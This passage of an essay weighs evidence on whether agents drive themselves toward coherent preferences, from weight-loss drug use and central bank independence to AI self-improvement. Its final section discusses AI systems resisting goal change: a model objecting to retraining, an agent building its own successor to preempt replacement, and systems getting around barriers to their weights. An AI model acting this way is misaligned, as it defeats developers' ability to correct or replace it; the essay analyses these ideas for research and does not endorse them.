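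People may also refuse medication because they see it as a sign of weak willpower. Someone who would rather lose weight by dieting, so that she can respect herself for it, may want to be just as consistent as someone who takes the drug.

### Why people stop

Most people without diabetes who start a GLP-1 drug stop within a year. *Beyond efficacy*, a 2026 review, reports that 32 percent of commercially insured Americans with obesity but no diabetes were still taking a GLP-1 drug 12 months after starting. The share was 47 percent for semaglutide and 19 percent for liraglutide, an older drug of the same type. A separate study of US health records found that 65 percent of people with obesity but no diabetes stopped within a year, compared with 47 percent of people with both conditions.

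At first sight, these figures favour the unwillingness explanation, which predicts that people will abandon the strongest tools. But people can stop for many reasons. *Real-world semaglutide in obesity cohort* followed 211 patients who began treatment, of whom 103 stopped in the first year. The table converts its percentages into numbers of patients:

| Reason for stopping | Patients |
|---|---|
| Too little weight loss | 23 |
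| Side effects | 22 |
| Lost contact with the clinic | 16 |
| Cost | 12 |
| Reached the weight they wanted | 11 |
| Switched to another treatment | 10 |
| Personal reasons | 6 |
| Unspecified | 3 |

Only 17 of the 103 clearly chose to stop for reasons other than the drug's price or performance. Of these, 11 had reached their desired weight and 6 had personal reasons. Even if everyone who lost contact or gave no reason had also chosen to stop for such reasons, the total would be 36, about a third. Most of the others found that the drug did too little, made them ill or cost too much. This supports the inability and low-payoff explanations more than unwillingness.

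The categories are not clear-cut. Ninety of the patients reported side effects, all mild to moderate, but only 22 stopped because of them. Some of those 22 may have had worse symptoms than the other patients or cared less about losing weight. Present bias could also have played a part, because patients feel the nausea immediately but have to wait for better health. Since weight tends to return after treatment, some of the 11 who stopped at their desired weight may have overestimated how well they would manage without the drug, which would be an example of unawareness.

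Larger studies rarely establish why people stop taking GLP-1 drugs. According to *Beyond efficacy*, cost is the main reason in the United States, but according to *Integrating Precision Nutrition with GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Therapy*, the most often cited reason is stomach and bowel trouble. Only two of the seven studies reviewed in *Persistence in GLP-1–Based Therapy Among Adults with Obesity and Type 2 Diabetes* recorded patients' own reasons, and side effects were the most common reason in those two.

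Price can't be the whole reason patients stop taking GLP-1 drugs, because many also stop in Britain, where the list price matters much less to them. *Real‐world persistence and dose titration of GLP‐1 receptor agonists* found that 41 percent of people there with type 2 diabetes stopped within a year, 28 percent within the first six months. In Denmark, only 21 percent of patients with diabetes stopped within a year, although those figures cover 2007 to 2020 and therefore mostly older drugs. A better test of how much price matters may come from the United States, where some people with Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, can now get certain GLP-1 drugs for $50 a month, according to HealthDay (2026). If they stop as often as other patients did, cost mattered less than it seemed.

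### What taking a drug shows about the drive

None of these studies discusses Omohundro's argument, so any conclusion about the drive toward rationality is an inference. But they are evidence against the idea that people always refuse to have their desires changed. About one American adult in nine is taking a drug that reduces a basic appetite, and many who stopped would presumably have continued if the drug had worked better or cost less.

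But taking the drug doesn't show that a person wants to be consistent. Suppose another woman has no present bias, and skipping the snack would cause her 13 units of hunger for the same 12 units of later health. She eats it, as she always planned to. If the drug reduces her hunger to 10 units, skipping the snack would leave her 2 units better off. She has good reason to take the drug, although she had no inconsistency to correct. People also want to lose weight for their health and appearance, and they would want these things whether or not their preferences were consistent.

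Demand for disulfiram is more informative in this respect, because the drug's only use is to penalize drinking that a person might otherwise choose. Refusal is much harder to interpret, because a drinker who refuses disulfiram may want to keep drinking or may want a treatment that doesn't threaten to make him ill.

Both kinds of drug treat a specific, recognized medical condition. A person can take one without deciding how to weigh today against next year in the rest of her life, a decision that a general repair would require.

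### Pills that might change who a person is

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people about drugs that would change broader traits. Their four studies are the most direct evidence that people may not want to repair themselves even when they could. Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, list the participants as 357 American university students who answered online surveys.

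Riis and colleagues had people rate how fundamental 19 traits were to a person's identity. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the traits from least to most fundamental, starting with reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness and ending with self-confidence, empathy and kindness. People were much more reluctant to enhance the traits they considered fundamental. For example, they were less willing to take a drug for social comfort than one for concentration. Medical Xpress' *Healthy people and enhancement drugs* (2008) reports that the most common reason for refusing a drug was that it would "fundamentally change who I am". Moral objections strongly predicted whether people wanted a drug to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

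Part of this pattern fits Omohundro's theory surprisingly well. He expects a rational system to improve its abilities but protect its goals. Similarly, a student who would accept a better memory but not a change in how kind she is may be guarding her values.

Self-control is harder to explain in this way, because it helps people reach almost any goal. It ranked tenth of the 19 traits, but Overcoming Bias' *Improved Cores Unwanted* points out that few participants wanted to improve it. Of the traits studied, it is probably the closest to what correcting present bias would change.

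This reluctance weakened when advertising slogans presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it. People became more interested in the drug, and they no longer preferred drugs for less fundamental traits. If a slogan can remove the objection, people may be unsure which changes threaten their identity. Someone might see a drug for self-control as an intrusion, or as a way to finally act like herself.

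### Later tests of the reluctance

A later survey did not find the same general pattern. In *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair with brain stimulation*, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018) asked 894 adults about an imaginary brain-stimulation device with no side effects. They used the eight most fundamental and the eight least fundamental traits from the earlier research. Half of the participants considered using the device on themselves, and the other half considered using it on other people.

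Overall, people were as willing to change fundamental traits as less fundamental ones. But they were more willing to change fundamental traits in others than in themselves, while for less fundamental traits this difference was small. This is some evidence that people are especially reluctant to change fundamental traits in themselves. Participants were told that the devices were scarce and were asked to use the whole rating scale, so their ratings measured their priorities better than their willingness to accept any change at all. The survey also left out self-control, which was in neither group of eight traits.

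People in this survey preferred restoring abilities after a brain injury to enhancing healthy ones. Immordino, Macis and colleagues found a similar preference in a representative sample of 5,556 Americans in *Human Enhancement Technologies* (2026). Each respondent read about one hypothetical technology, such as an implant or a genetic treatment, with randomly chosen features. About 53 percent said they would adopt it. Describing the same change as an enhancement rather than a restoration lowered that share by about five percentage points, as much as the prospect of severe side effects did.

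The researchers also asked those who refused a technology for health or productivity how large the benefit would have to be to change their minds. About 28 percent of respondents would not adopt it however large the benefit. Calling the technology an enhancement raised this share by about 9 percentage points, while severe side effects raised it by only 3.5. People who refused often mentioned human nature, moral limits and dependence. Low payoff is hard to accept as the explanation when no benefit would change their minds, although the offers were hypothetical and respondents gave up nothing by refusing.

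This result also suggests that people may be less willing to change themselves than the popularity of weight-loss drugs would lead us to expect. Obesity and alcohol dependence count as illnesses, so treating them looks like restoring health. Ordinary present bias isn't considered an illness, so people might see a drug that removed it as an enhancement, even if it would help them just as much.

### Reluctance without any drug

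People may avoid changing a fundamental trait simply because they are satisfied with it. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits, without mentioning a drug. The participants were less interested in changing their honesty, compassion and fairness than their anxiety, sociability or productiveness. The 958 people who knew them well and were asked what changes they would like to see in them had the same priorities.

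Sun and Jonathan Berman then tested several explanations in *What's In It for Me?*, which reports four studies of people in Britain. People saw fewer faults in their moral traits and expected other improvements to do more for their goals and happiness. They were especially keen to improve traits that would help them reach their goals, such as intelligence and efficiency. The results did not support another explanation, that people avoid changing traits on which much of the rest of their personality depends.

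These findings support the explanation that people see little benefit in changing themselves, rather than that they are unwilling to change. They also fit fairly well with Omohundro's view that agents value whatever helps them reach their goals. But the studies explain why people care less about becoming more moral, and kindness and empathy are only two of the traits that Riis and colleagues asked about. They don't explain why students would turn down a pill for self-control, which should help with almost any goal.

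Perhaps the students thought they already had enough self-control. The gym members who expected to exercise far more often than they did might have given the same answer for the same reason. A more revealing experiment would first show people how often they break their own plans and then ask whether they would take the pill.

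## Institutions that bind people or correct their judgment

Someone who can't keep to a plan alone may manage it at work, where a manager asks every Friday whether the report is finished. Perhaps groups help people achieve a consistency they lack individually. If so, the drive toward rationality might work through groups, with people changing the rules they live under because they can't change how their own minds work.

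Deciding as a group doesn't guarantee consistency, even when each member's preferences are coherent. Suppose three friends vote on where to live. Anna's order of preference is Memphis, New York, Chicago. Ben's is New York, Chicago, Memphis, and Clara's is Chicago, Memphis, New York. By two votes to one, the group prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, so it has the same circular preferences as Omohundro's traveller. Requiring a unanimous vote for every move would keep the friends from moving in circles, but it would not give the group a coherent ranking.

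### Promises that a rational government would break

Governments have a form of time inconsistency that doesn't come from present bias. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a rational government that wants only what its citizens want will often prefer to break its own promises. Their main example is inflation. They assume that

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*,

where u is unemployment, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ measures how much surprises matter. When there is no surprise, unemployment is u*. One reason for such a relationship is that firms and workers agree on wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people.

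In an invented example of the problem, u* is 5 percent, λ is 0.5, and both the government and its citizens want to minimize x² + 16u.

| Inflation people expect | Actual inflation | Unemployment | x² + 16u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 80 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 64 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 96 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 112 |

The government announces that prices will not rise. If people believe this and set their wages accordingly, the government can do better by letting prices rise 4 percent, which lowers the total from 80 to 64. But people who understand the government's position will expect 4 percent inflation from the start. The government's best choice is then to let prices rise by that much, because keeping them stable would push unemployment up to 7 percent. The country ends up with 4 percent inflation and no reduction in unemployment.

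Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem does not come from short-sightedness. The government gives the future its full weight and its goals never change, but it wants to break the promise because people have already acted on it by the time it falls due. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even when all households are identical, so it does not require citizens to disagree with each other. Flood protection poses the same problem. A government may prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but people build there because they know it will want to protect the houses once they exist.

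Even a coherent agent can need a commitment device. The government's β is already 1, so it has no present bias to correct. A country that binds its government to a rule on inflation is closer to the general burning his bridges than to a smoker handing over his savings, so such rules are poor evidence that people are correcting an irrational preference.

### Central bank independence

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules so that everyone could see when a government broke one. They suggested that Congress might pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after a two-year delay, which would make surprises difficult.

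Many governments instead gave control of interest rates to central banks, whose officials are hard for ministers to instruct or dismiss. These officials could still surprise people with inflation, but they don't face elections, and the law often requires them to put stable prices first. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff pointed out that it also helps to appoint someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who minimized x² + 4u would choose 1 percent inflation. People would expect 1 percent, and unemployment would stay at 5 percent. The total by the citizens' own measure would be 81 instead of 96, so they would be better off with a banker who doesn't share their values.

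The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this research and calls them arguably an important reason for the low and stable inflation that followed. In a 1993 study of industrial countries, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found the pattern the theory predicts, with lower inflation where central banks were more independent and no clear difference in unemployment or growth.

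However, countries did not adopt independent central banks at random. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 may have wanted both a strict central bank and stable prices, and they might have punished any government that let prices rise. Independence also did not prevent high inflation in the United States and the euro area in 2022, but that inflation followed large shocks to energy and supply chains, which are a different problem from the temptation to break a promise.

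### Whom constitutions bind

In his book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Jon Elster interpreted independent central banks and regular elections as ways for a democracy to bind itself. He later decided he had taken this idea too seriously. In his self-critical essay *Ulises revisitado*, he quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too extreme but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially a form of self-binding.

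That view is old. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes Spinoza's comparison of Ulysses to kings who instruct their judges to ignore any royal order that breaks the law. But such restrictions are usually imposed by others. The French constitution of 1791, for example, barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. Louis XVI had no part in writing this restriction. The victorious assembly imposed it to protect itself from him, because he had threatened it with troops in 1789.

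A majority can also use a constitution against people who will outvote it later. Suppose that 51 percent of an assembly wants to protect property owners but expects to lose its majority. The majority can restrain its opponents, and give up nothing itself, by writing the protection into the constitution and requiring a two-thirds vote to remove it. Elster also withdrew his claim that voters gave up the power to recall their representatives at will in order to guard against their own impulses. He thinks the arrangement has more to do with what politicians wanted.

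Even a country that wants to bind itself has no outsider to enforce the commitment, apart from a few international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Constitutions therefore make changes difficult but not impossible, unlike the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. India's parliament, for example, has regularly amended the constitution in response to Supreme Court rulings against its laws.

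Elster accepts some cases as real self-binding. Hungary's constituent assembly of 1989–90 created a court that could strike down parliament's own laws. In 1992 the Czech parliament barred the government from running the central bank, although the government came from the same majority that passed the restriction. In both cases, the people who voted for the restriction could expect it to apply to them.

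Elster distinguishes between the effect of a rule and the reason people adopted it. Sweden requires two successive parliaments to approve a constitutional amendment, which can protect the country from hasty decisions whatever the reason for the rule. Rules that require more than a simple majority can also prevent circular votes like that of the three friends, although nobody introduced them for this purpose. A political system may therefore become more consistent without anyone trying to make it so.

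### Germany's debt brake

Germany wrote a limit on government borrowing, known as the debt brake, into its constitution in 2009. In normal times, the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the business cycle, could be at most 0.35 percent of GDP, or about €15 billion a year based on Germany's 2024 GDP. The states could not run such deficits at all. The limits took full effect only in 2016 for the federal government and in 2020 for the states, so the politicians who voted for them were mostly binding their successors.

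The rule constrained the government to some extent. Parliament could suspend it in an emergency, as it did during the pandemic, but in November 2023 the Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund.

In February 2025 Germany's Christian Democrats won an election after promising to keep the debt brake. Within weeks they agreed with the Social Democrats and the Greens to loosen it. Defence and related spending above 1 percent of GDP would no longer count towards the limit, and the states could borrow a little. A new infrastructure fund could borrow €500 billion, more than the federal government could have borrowed in thirty years at the old limit. In the newly elected parliament, other parties would have had enough seats to block the change. The outgoing parliament therefore met again in March and passed it by 513 votes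 to 207, with 24 votes to spare.

Part of this looks like a reasonable response to news, since many Germans had begun to doubt that the United States would defend Europe. The infrastructure fund is harder to explain as a response to news, because the poor condition of Germany's bridges and railways was well known during the campaign. But the original rule may also have been a mistake, because it treated borrowing for a bridge that would last sixty years much like borrowing for this year's pensions.

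In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The German case has no agreed answer, because people who think the 2009 majority was prudent will see the amendment as a lapse, while those who think it was too frightened of debt will see it as a correction.

### Deadlines that nobody asked for

Schools and employers restrict people every day, mostly without being asked. David Laibson's 2018 lecture, *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium*, begins with college teachers like himself, who give surprise quizzes, take attendance, ban laptops and set separate deadlines for a paper's topic, first draft and final draft. Most students don't welcome these practices, and colleges prefer to advertise their climbing walls and juice bars. Laibson uses the term private paternalism for practices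 like these, in which private institutions advance people's interests by restricting their freedom.

He finds the practice puzzling. If people understood their own present bias, they would look for strict employers, and employers would boast of being strict. If people didn't understand it, they would avoid strict employers, and firms would make more money by exploiting their mistake.

The earlier example of effort, with a cost of ½e², an output of e and a β of 0.7, shows how a firm could do that. A naive worker expects to make the full effort of 1. By Laibson's formulas, a competitive firm could offer her about 1.06 for full effort, which is more than full effort produces, and 0.7 for an effort of 0.7. She accepts because she expects to gain 1.06 − 0.5 = 0.56. But on the day, full effort is worth only 0.7 × 1.06 − 0.5, or about 0.245, to her. An effort of 0.7 is worth just as much, so she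 chooses that instead, as the firm planned, and her real gain is 0.455. A strict firm that allowed only full effort and paid 1 for it would have given her 0.5, but its offer looked worse to her than the 0.56 she expected.

Laibson's solution is that people rarely choose jobs by predicting their own behaviour, because real jobs are too complicated for that. Instead, they ask employees how they like their jobs, read ratings and look at pay. In retrospect, workers at the strict firm have gained 0.5 and workers at the other firm 0.455. An applicant who compares their reports will choose the strict firm without understanding why its workers are better off. Competition then favours strict firms, even if every worker believes she needs no supervision. Strict firms have no reason to advertise their strictness, because applicants would see it only as a drawback. The arrangement also depends on workers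 being unable to switch jobs as soon as the work becomes unpleasant.

Relying on other people's experience helps because people judge others more accurately than themselves. Laibson describes an experiment by the economist Anastassia Fedyk in which participants' average β was 0.82. They estimated other people's β at 0.87 but their own at 1.03, which means they expected to have no present bias. But someone this confident about herself may also think other people's experience doesn't apply to her.

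This is a model, and Laibson calls for research to test it. Employers have other reasons to set deadlines, such as coordinating a team or getting more work out of people. Laibson cites the historian Gregory Clark's argument that workers in the Industrial Revolution effectively hired capitalists to discipline them, but workers with no other options might have disagreed. In Laibson's model, competition for workers and honest information about jobs keep strictness in the workers' interest. He agrees that firms often exploit customers who are unaware of their bias and lack such information, as with gambling and credit cards.

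### Automatic pension saving

People can learn little from current employees about how well a job prepares workers for retirement decades later, so Laibson thinks governments may need to step in there. One popular policy is automatic enrolment, in which workers contribute to a pension plan unless they opt out. Another is automatic escalation, in which their contributions rise over time unless they refuse.

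Automatic enrolment works partly because of the same procrastination that keeps people from saving. Opting out takes effort now, so a present-biased worker puts it off and keeps saving. This works even if she doesn't know she is present-biased, and it leaves her β unchanged.

NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reports that about 95 percent of workers hired under automatic enrolment at 6 percent of pay were participating in their retirement plan by their second month. Among workers hired before automatic enrolment began, participation was about 55 percent after the first few months but rose to 80 percent within 20 months, so many of them were only slow to join.

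In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured the long-run effect of automatic saving policies at nine American firms that introduced them between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Using the method earlier research suggested, they estimated that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6 percent of income. The estimate fell to 0.6 percent when they accounted for what happened later. For someone who earns $60,000, that is $360 a year instead of $1,560.

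The effect shrank for four reasons:

- Employees whom nobody had enrolled automatically raised their own contributions over time and partly caught up.
- Many people refused escalation. In a wider group of 21 plans, 43 percent of employees accepted it on the first date and 29 percent on the third, while earlier work had suggested about 85 percent.
- Many employees left before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions.
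- People who left a firm withdrew 42 percent of the money in their accounts.

Nine firms is a small sample, and the estimate depends partly on how many people accept escalation. When Choi and colleagues used the higher acceptance rates that Vanguard, a large investment company, had found among its clients, the combined effect of enrolment and escalation rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of income, still much less than the early estimates.

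The withdrawals make sense if the policy worked partly because of present bias. While a worker stays in her job, she saves by doing nothing. When she leaves and can withdraw the money, the same impatience makes her want to spend it. Some withdrawals are surely sensible, since people who have lost a job may need cash. But an arrangement that relies on a person's inconsistency without correcting it stops helping her when her circumstances change.

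### Procedures that catch mistakes

Organizations also try to correct errors of judgment. Chicago Booth's *Not Beyond Repair* quotes a sceptic's question about research on human bias: "If we are so stupid, how did we get to the moon?" It summarizes an answer by Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman, who argued in 1998 that organizational practices they call "cognitive repairs" can compensate for the shortcomings of individuals. These practices can work around a person's habits of thought without changing them, so in the terms used here they do not repair the person.

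Toyota's "five whys" is a familiar procedure of this kind. When a machine stops, people tend to accept the first explanation, such as a blown fuse. Toyota's workers had to keep asking why until they reached a cause worth fixing, such as a missing filter that let metal scraps into a pump. An engineer who followed the rule at work might still accept the first explanation when her own car broke down.

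Checking each other's work also helps, but it usually reduces one kind of error while increasing another. Suppose each manager approves 70 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, and managers err independently.

| Who has to approve | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 70% | 30% |
| Both of two managers | 49% | 9% |
| Either of two managers | 91% | 51% |
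| At least two of three managers | 78% | 22% |

Only a majority vote of three managers does better than a single manager in both columns, but it takes three times as much work. The gain would disappear if all three managers made the same mistakes. This is a serious limit because, as *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (1991) observes, people can have biases that neither they nor anyone else notices.

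Organizations can also have biases. Balarezo, Foss and Nielsen (2024) argue that biases and the way people frame problems can obstruct learning in individuals, groups and whole organizations. Their work is theoretical, so they propose management practices that could reduce these obstacles but do not measure how well the practices work.

### Whether the consistency belongs to the person

One test is to remove the institution and see how consistently people still behave. The pension withdrawals suggest that much of the extra saving depended on the workplace. Laibson similarly believes that a substantial part of his own productivity comes from the university around him, and that it would plummet if he became self-employed. At home, he once bought a $3,000 treadmill and used it fewer than ten times. His wife gets him to turn off his email at ten, but he goes to McDonald's when she is away.

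The same test shows that individuals have some consistency of their own. The employees who joined a pension plan without automatic enrolment eventually did for themselves much of what the policy would have done. If Strotz was right about upbringing, outside discipline can become part of a person over time, though Laibson's treadmill suggests that years of deadlines at work don't necessarily have this effect.

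These institutions also probably don't come from a drive within the person. Legislators and employers introduced automatic saving, and workers went along with it mostly by doing nothing. In Laibson's model, competition selects strict firms even if nobody understands why they succeed. Competition in this model can improve a worker's behaviour while leaving her as present-biased as before, whereas Omohundro expects it to make agents more rational. In the credit card market, competition rewards firms for finding customers' weaknesses and profiting from them.

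Organizations come closer than individuals do to what Omohundro describes. People in a company can read its procedures, find the one that led to a mistake, and rewrite it, which nobody can do with their own brain. People do make such corrections when they can, which gives some support to the inability explanation. The organization can then be more coherent than any of its members, and some people expect the same of processes built from AI models.

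But somebody has to decide what the organization is trying to achieve. Toyota's managers could agree that they wanted fewer stopped machines. Anna, Ben and Clara have no such common goal, and neither do the parties that disagree about Germany's debt. The unwillingness explanation applies to these groups, because better procedures can settle who wins a vote without making the group's preferences coherent.

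## Which human limits on self-change an AI system would share

Toyota's engineers can correct a bad procedure because they can read and rewrite it. People can also open and edit an AI model. It consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Anyone who has the computer file containing the weights can copy it, change it, run the changed version, and go back to the old one if the result is bad.

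Nobody can edit a brain directly, the way one can edit a file, which is why the idea that humans don't improve themselves more because they can't appeals to Omohundro's defenders. But to improve itself, an agent with an editable file also has to understand what it is editing, test the change, have the resources to make it, and be fairly sure that it won't damage the agent's goals.

### Access and understanding

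People can change their own motives only indirectly. A weight-loss drug can reduce a woman's hunger, but no drug will change her present-bias parameter, β, from 0.7 to 1. Every number in an AI system can be changed, though not necessarily by the system itself. Companies usually keep the weights of their best models on their own computers, and a model that writes code for a customer normally has no more access to those weights than the customer does. Omohundro expects a capable system to get around such barriers, but until one does, only the developer has that access.

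Access also helps less than one might expect, because a trained model doesn't store its preferences in one place. A simple program might store its discount rate as one number on one line, which anybody could correct. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) explains that programmers write down a modern system's training objective, so anyone can read and copy it, but the goals the model learns during training are scattered across billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to read them.

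Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have worked on this problem for years. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, though translating its internal activity into text is going better. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

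Besides difficulty, Lindsey gives two reasons for the change, a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and a concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. If they do, a model that reread its written reasoning to find out why it had acted would get an incomplete answer, much as people do when they try to explain their impulses.

Some researchers are far more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, they could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of them. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. In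 *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds the work impressive but points out that outsiders don't know whether the methods apply to models whose designs the labs keep secret.

Even if Cammarata is right, a system would need to know more than what each neuron responds to in order to repair present bias. It would have to find the neurons that together make it favour today over tomorrow, and know what else those neurons do.

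A system could also change itself without this understanding, by training itself further on examples of the desired behaviour. Developers routinely change models this way. This is more like taking a drug than correcting a line of code, because the training may also alter things that nobody meant to change.

### Testing and cost

A person has to test a new way of living on herself, and she never finds out what she would have done otherwise. An AI system could change a copy of itself, then give the copy and the original the same problems. Suppose the change causes a serious mistake in one situation out of 1,000. The chance of missing it in n independent tests is 0.999ⁿ, or about 37 percent after 1,000 tests and 5 percent after 3,000. A copy might get through 3,000 tests in an afternoon, while no person could try out a new habit that many times before adopting it.

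The tests can only reveal faults that show up in the situations they include. Omohundro's bird would have passed any test drawn from situations its ancestors had met, because none of those involved a shiny bumper. Somebody also has to judge the results, and a present-biased system might approve of a more patient copy when planning for next month but reject it when there is something to enjoy today.

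Copying makes repair much cheaper as well. On the earlier reckoning, a repair pays only when the total loss from a fault, nL, exceeds the cost of the repair, C, plus the expected damage to other values, qV. If a system runs as N copies, the fault harms every copy and the repair endangers every copy, but somebody has to pay for the repair only once. Dividing by N gives the condition for each copy:

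nL > C/N + qV.

In the warranty example, the fault cost $1,200 in all and the longer course $2,000. Shared among 1,000 copies, the course would cost only $2 each, but each copy would still face the same risk to something worth $100,000. If the chance of damage is 1 percent, the expected loss is $1,000 per copy and the repair is barely worth making. At 2 percent, the expected loss rises to $2,000, which is more than the fault costs, so the repair isn't worth making even if it is free.

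For an AI system with many copies, the decision to change itself depends mostly on whether the change is safe. Testing can reduce the danger, but any mistake the tests miss will reach every copy.

### Developers who train a model's successor

AI systems already help to improve AI, though mostly not by changing themselves. The best evidence of how much they contribute is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an evaluation group that spent 11 weeks studying the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

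The 80 percent is a share of the speed-up, not of the research. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, then on the simplest reading AI accounted for 0.8 of that 1-point increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2.

These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the method of analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

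Even on the highest estimate, this isn't self-modification in Omohundro's sense. A model that helps run experiments at Anthropic is working on its successor, and the company decides what the successor should be like. The pressure toward coherence comes from the developers, which is one of the routes Grace describes. Developers have little reason to look for a fault that does them no harm, and they may prefer to keep one that makes the model pleasant to use. The assessment also relied largely on tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show whether the successors have more coherent preferences.

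The distinction may become harder to draw. If a model chose the training data for the next model, ran the training and checked the results, while people approved only a summary, it would have much influence over its successor's values. It might then have reason to care whether the successor shared its goals.

### Whether an AI system would want to improve itself

The usual argument for self-improvement is that a more capable system will do better at almost any goal. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replies that the system will benefit only if the improved version keeps the same goal. Like people who build a powerful AI system, an AI system that builds a more powerful one runs the risk that the new system will pursue a different goal from its builder's and be capable enough to achieve it.

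In his example, programmers train a system to make paper clips. It makes them by bending metal, and because training rewards the bending, it may come to value bent metal instead of paper clips. Suppose it then trains a stronger successor with the programmers' original objective. The successor finds that casting clips is more efficient than bending them and learns to value casting. The programmers would consider this an improvement, but by the older system's values, the successor would be wasting metal. The older system would face the same danger if it retrained itself instead of building a successor.

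Experiments have produced milder versions of this. Salib describes one in which researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Training always included more chests than keys, so the system learned to collect every key. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all before opening the last chest. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but people value food and sex for their own sake, and they continued to do so after Darwin explained where those desires came from.

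In his view, whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing this danger, and controlling what the improved system will value.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger, improvement, control | Waits until it can control the result |
| Recognizing danger, control, improvement | Waits until it has both remaining abilities |
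| Improvement, recognizing danger, control | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can control the result |
| Improvement, control, recognizing danger | Improves without pausing |
| Control before both of the others | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely, because it runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. Most people can understand why a powerful AI system might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody can yet reliably control what such a system values. He therefore predicted in 2024 that progress would level off once systems reached roughly human ability, at least if the systems had any influence over it.

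Progress at Anthropic has instead sped up, partly with the help of AI systems. This doesn't refute Salib's argument, which was about systems that pursue their own goals, because the models at Anthropic mostly do what researchers ask. But it shows that understanding the danger, which Salib noted GPT-4 could already explain, isn't enough to make a system hold back. The system also has to care about keeping its goals. Models occasionally show signs of this. *1a3orn's shortform* reproduces a letter in which a Claude model objected to training that would make it dismiss animal welfare.

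Several readers of an online version of the essay objected that a system could improve in many ways without changing its goals, such as by running on faster processors, learning more facts, or training small programs to do particular jobs. Salib accepts that faster hardware is fairly safe. But he adds that a system might need to build a factory to get it, which people would probably notice, and that a mind running at a very different speed might develop different priorities. He is warier of copying. If a system's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, an exact copy has the same goal for itself, and the two become rivals. One reader suggested deleting each copy after it had finished a single task.

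Another objection was that simple goals are easier to preserve. A system that cares only about paper clips could check its successor's goal more easily than a system with values as varied as a person's, so it would have less reason to wait. Someone else doubted that the number of values matters much, because the hard part is getting a successor to reliably adopt any chosen goal.

An agent might also accept the risk of building a successor that doesn't share its goals because waiting is worse. If a system expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that has a 5 percent chance of sharing its goals, it should prefer to build a successor that has a 60 percent chance.

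These are good objections where capability is concerned, but they give much less support to the drive toward rationality. Faster processors don't make preferences consistent. The woman who takes ten minutes of massage today over eleven tomorrow would make the same choice if she thought a thousand times faster. An agent with conflicting preferences has to weaken or give up some of them to become coherent, which changes its goals. The point about simple goals even counts against the drive. An agent with one simple goal can preserve it easily but has few conflicts to remove, while an agent with many conflicting values has more conflicts to remove and could lose more of what it values by removing them.

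Some repairs avoid this difficulty. The gambler who gave each of two horses a 60 percent chance can correct his probabilities without changing what he wants, and the circular traveller can drop a slight preference for Memphis to save money. The difficulty arises when an agent cares a lot about both sides of a conflict.

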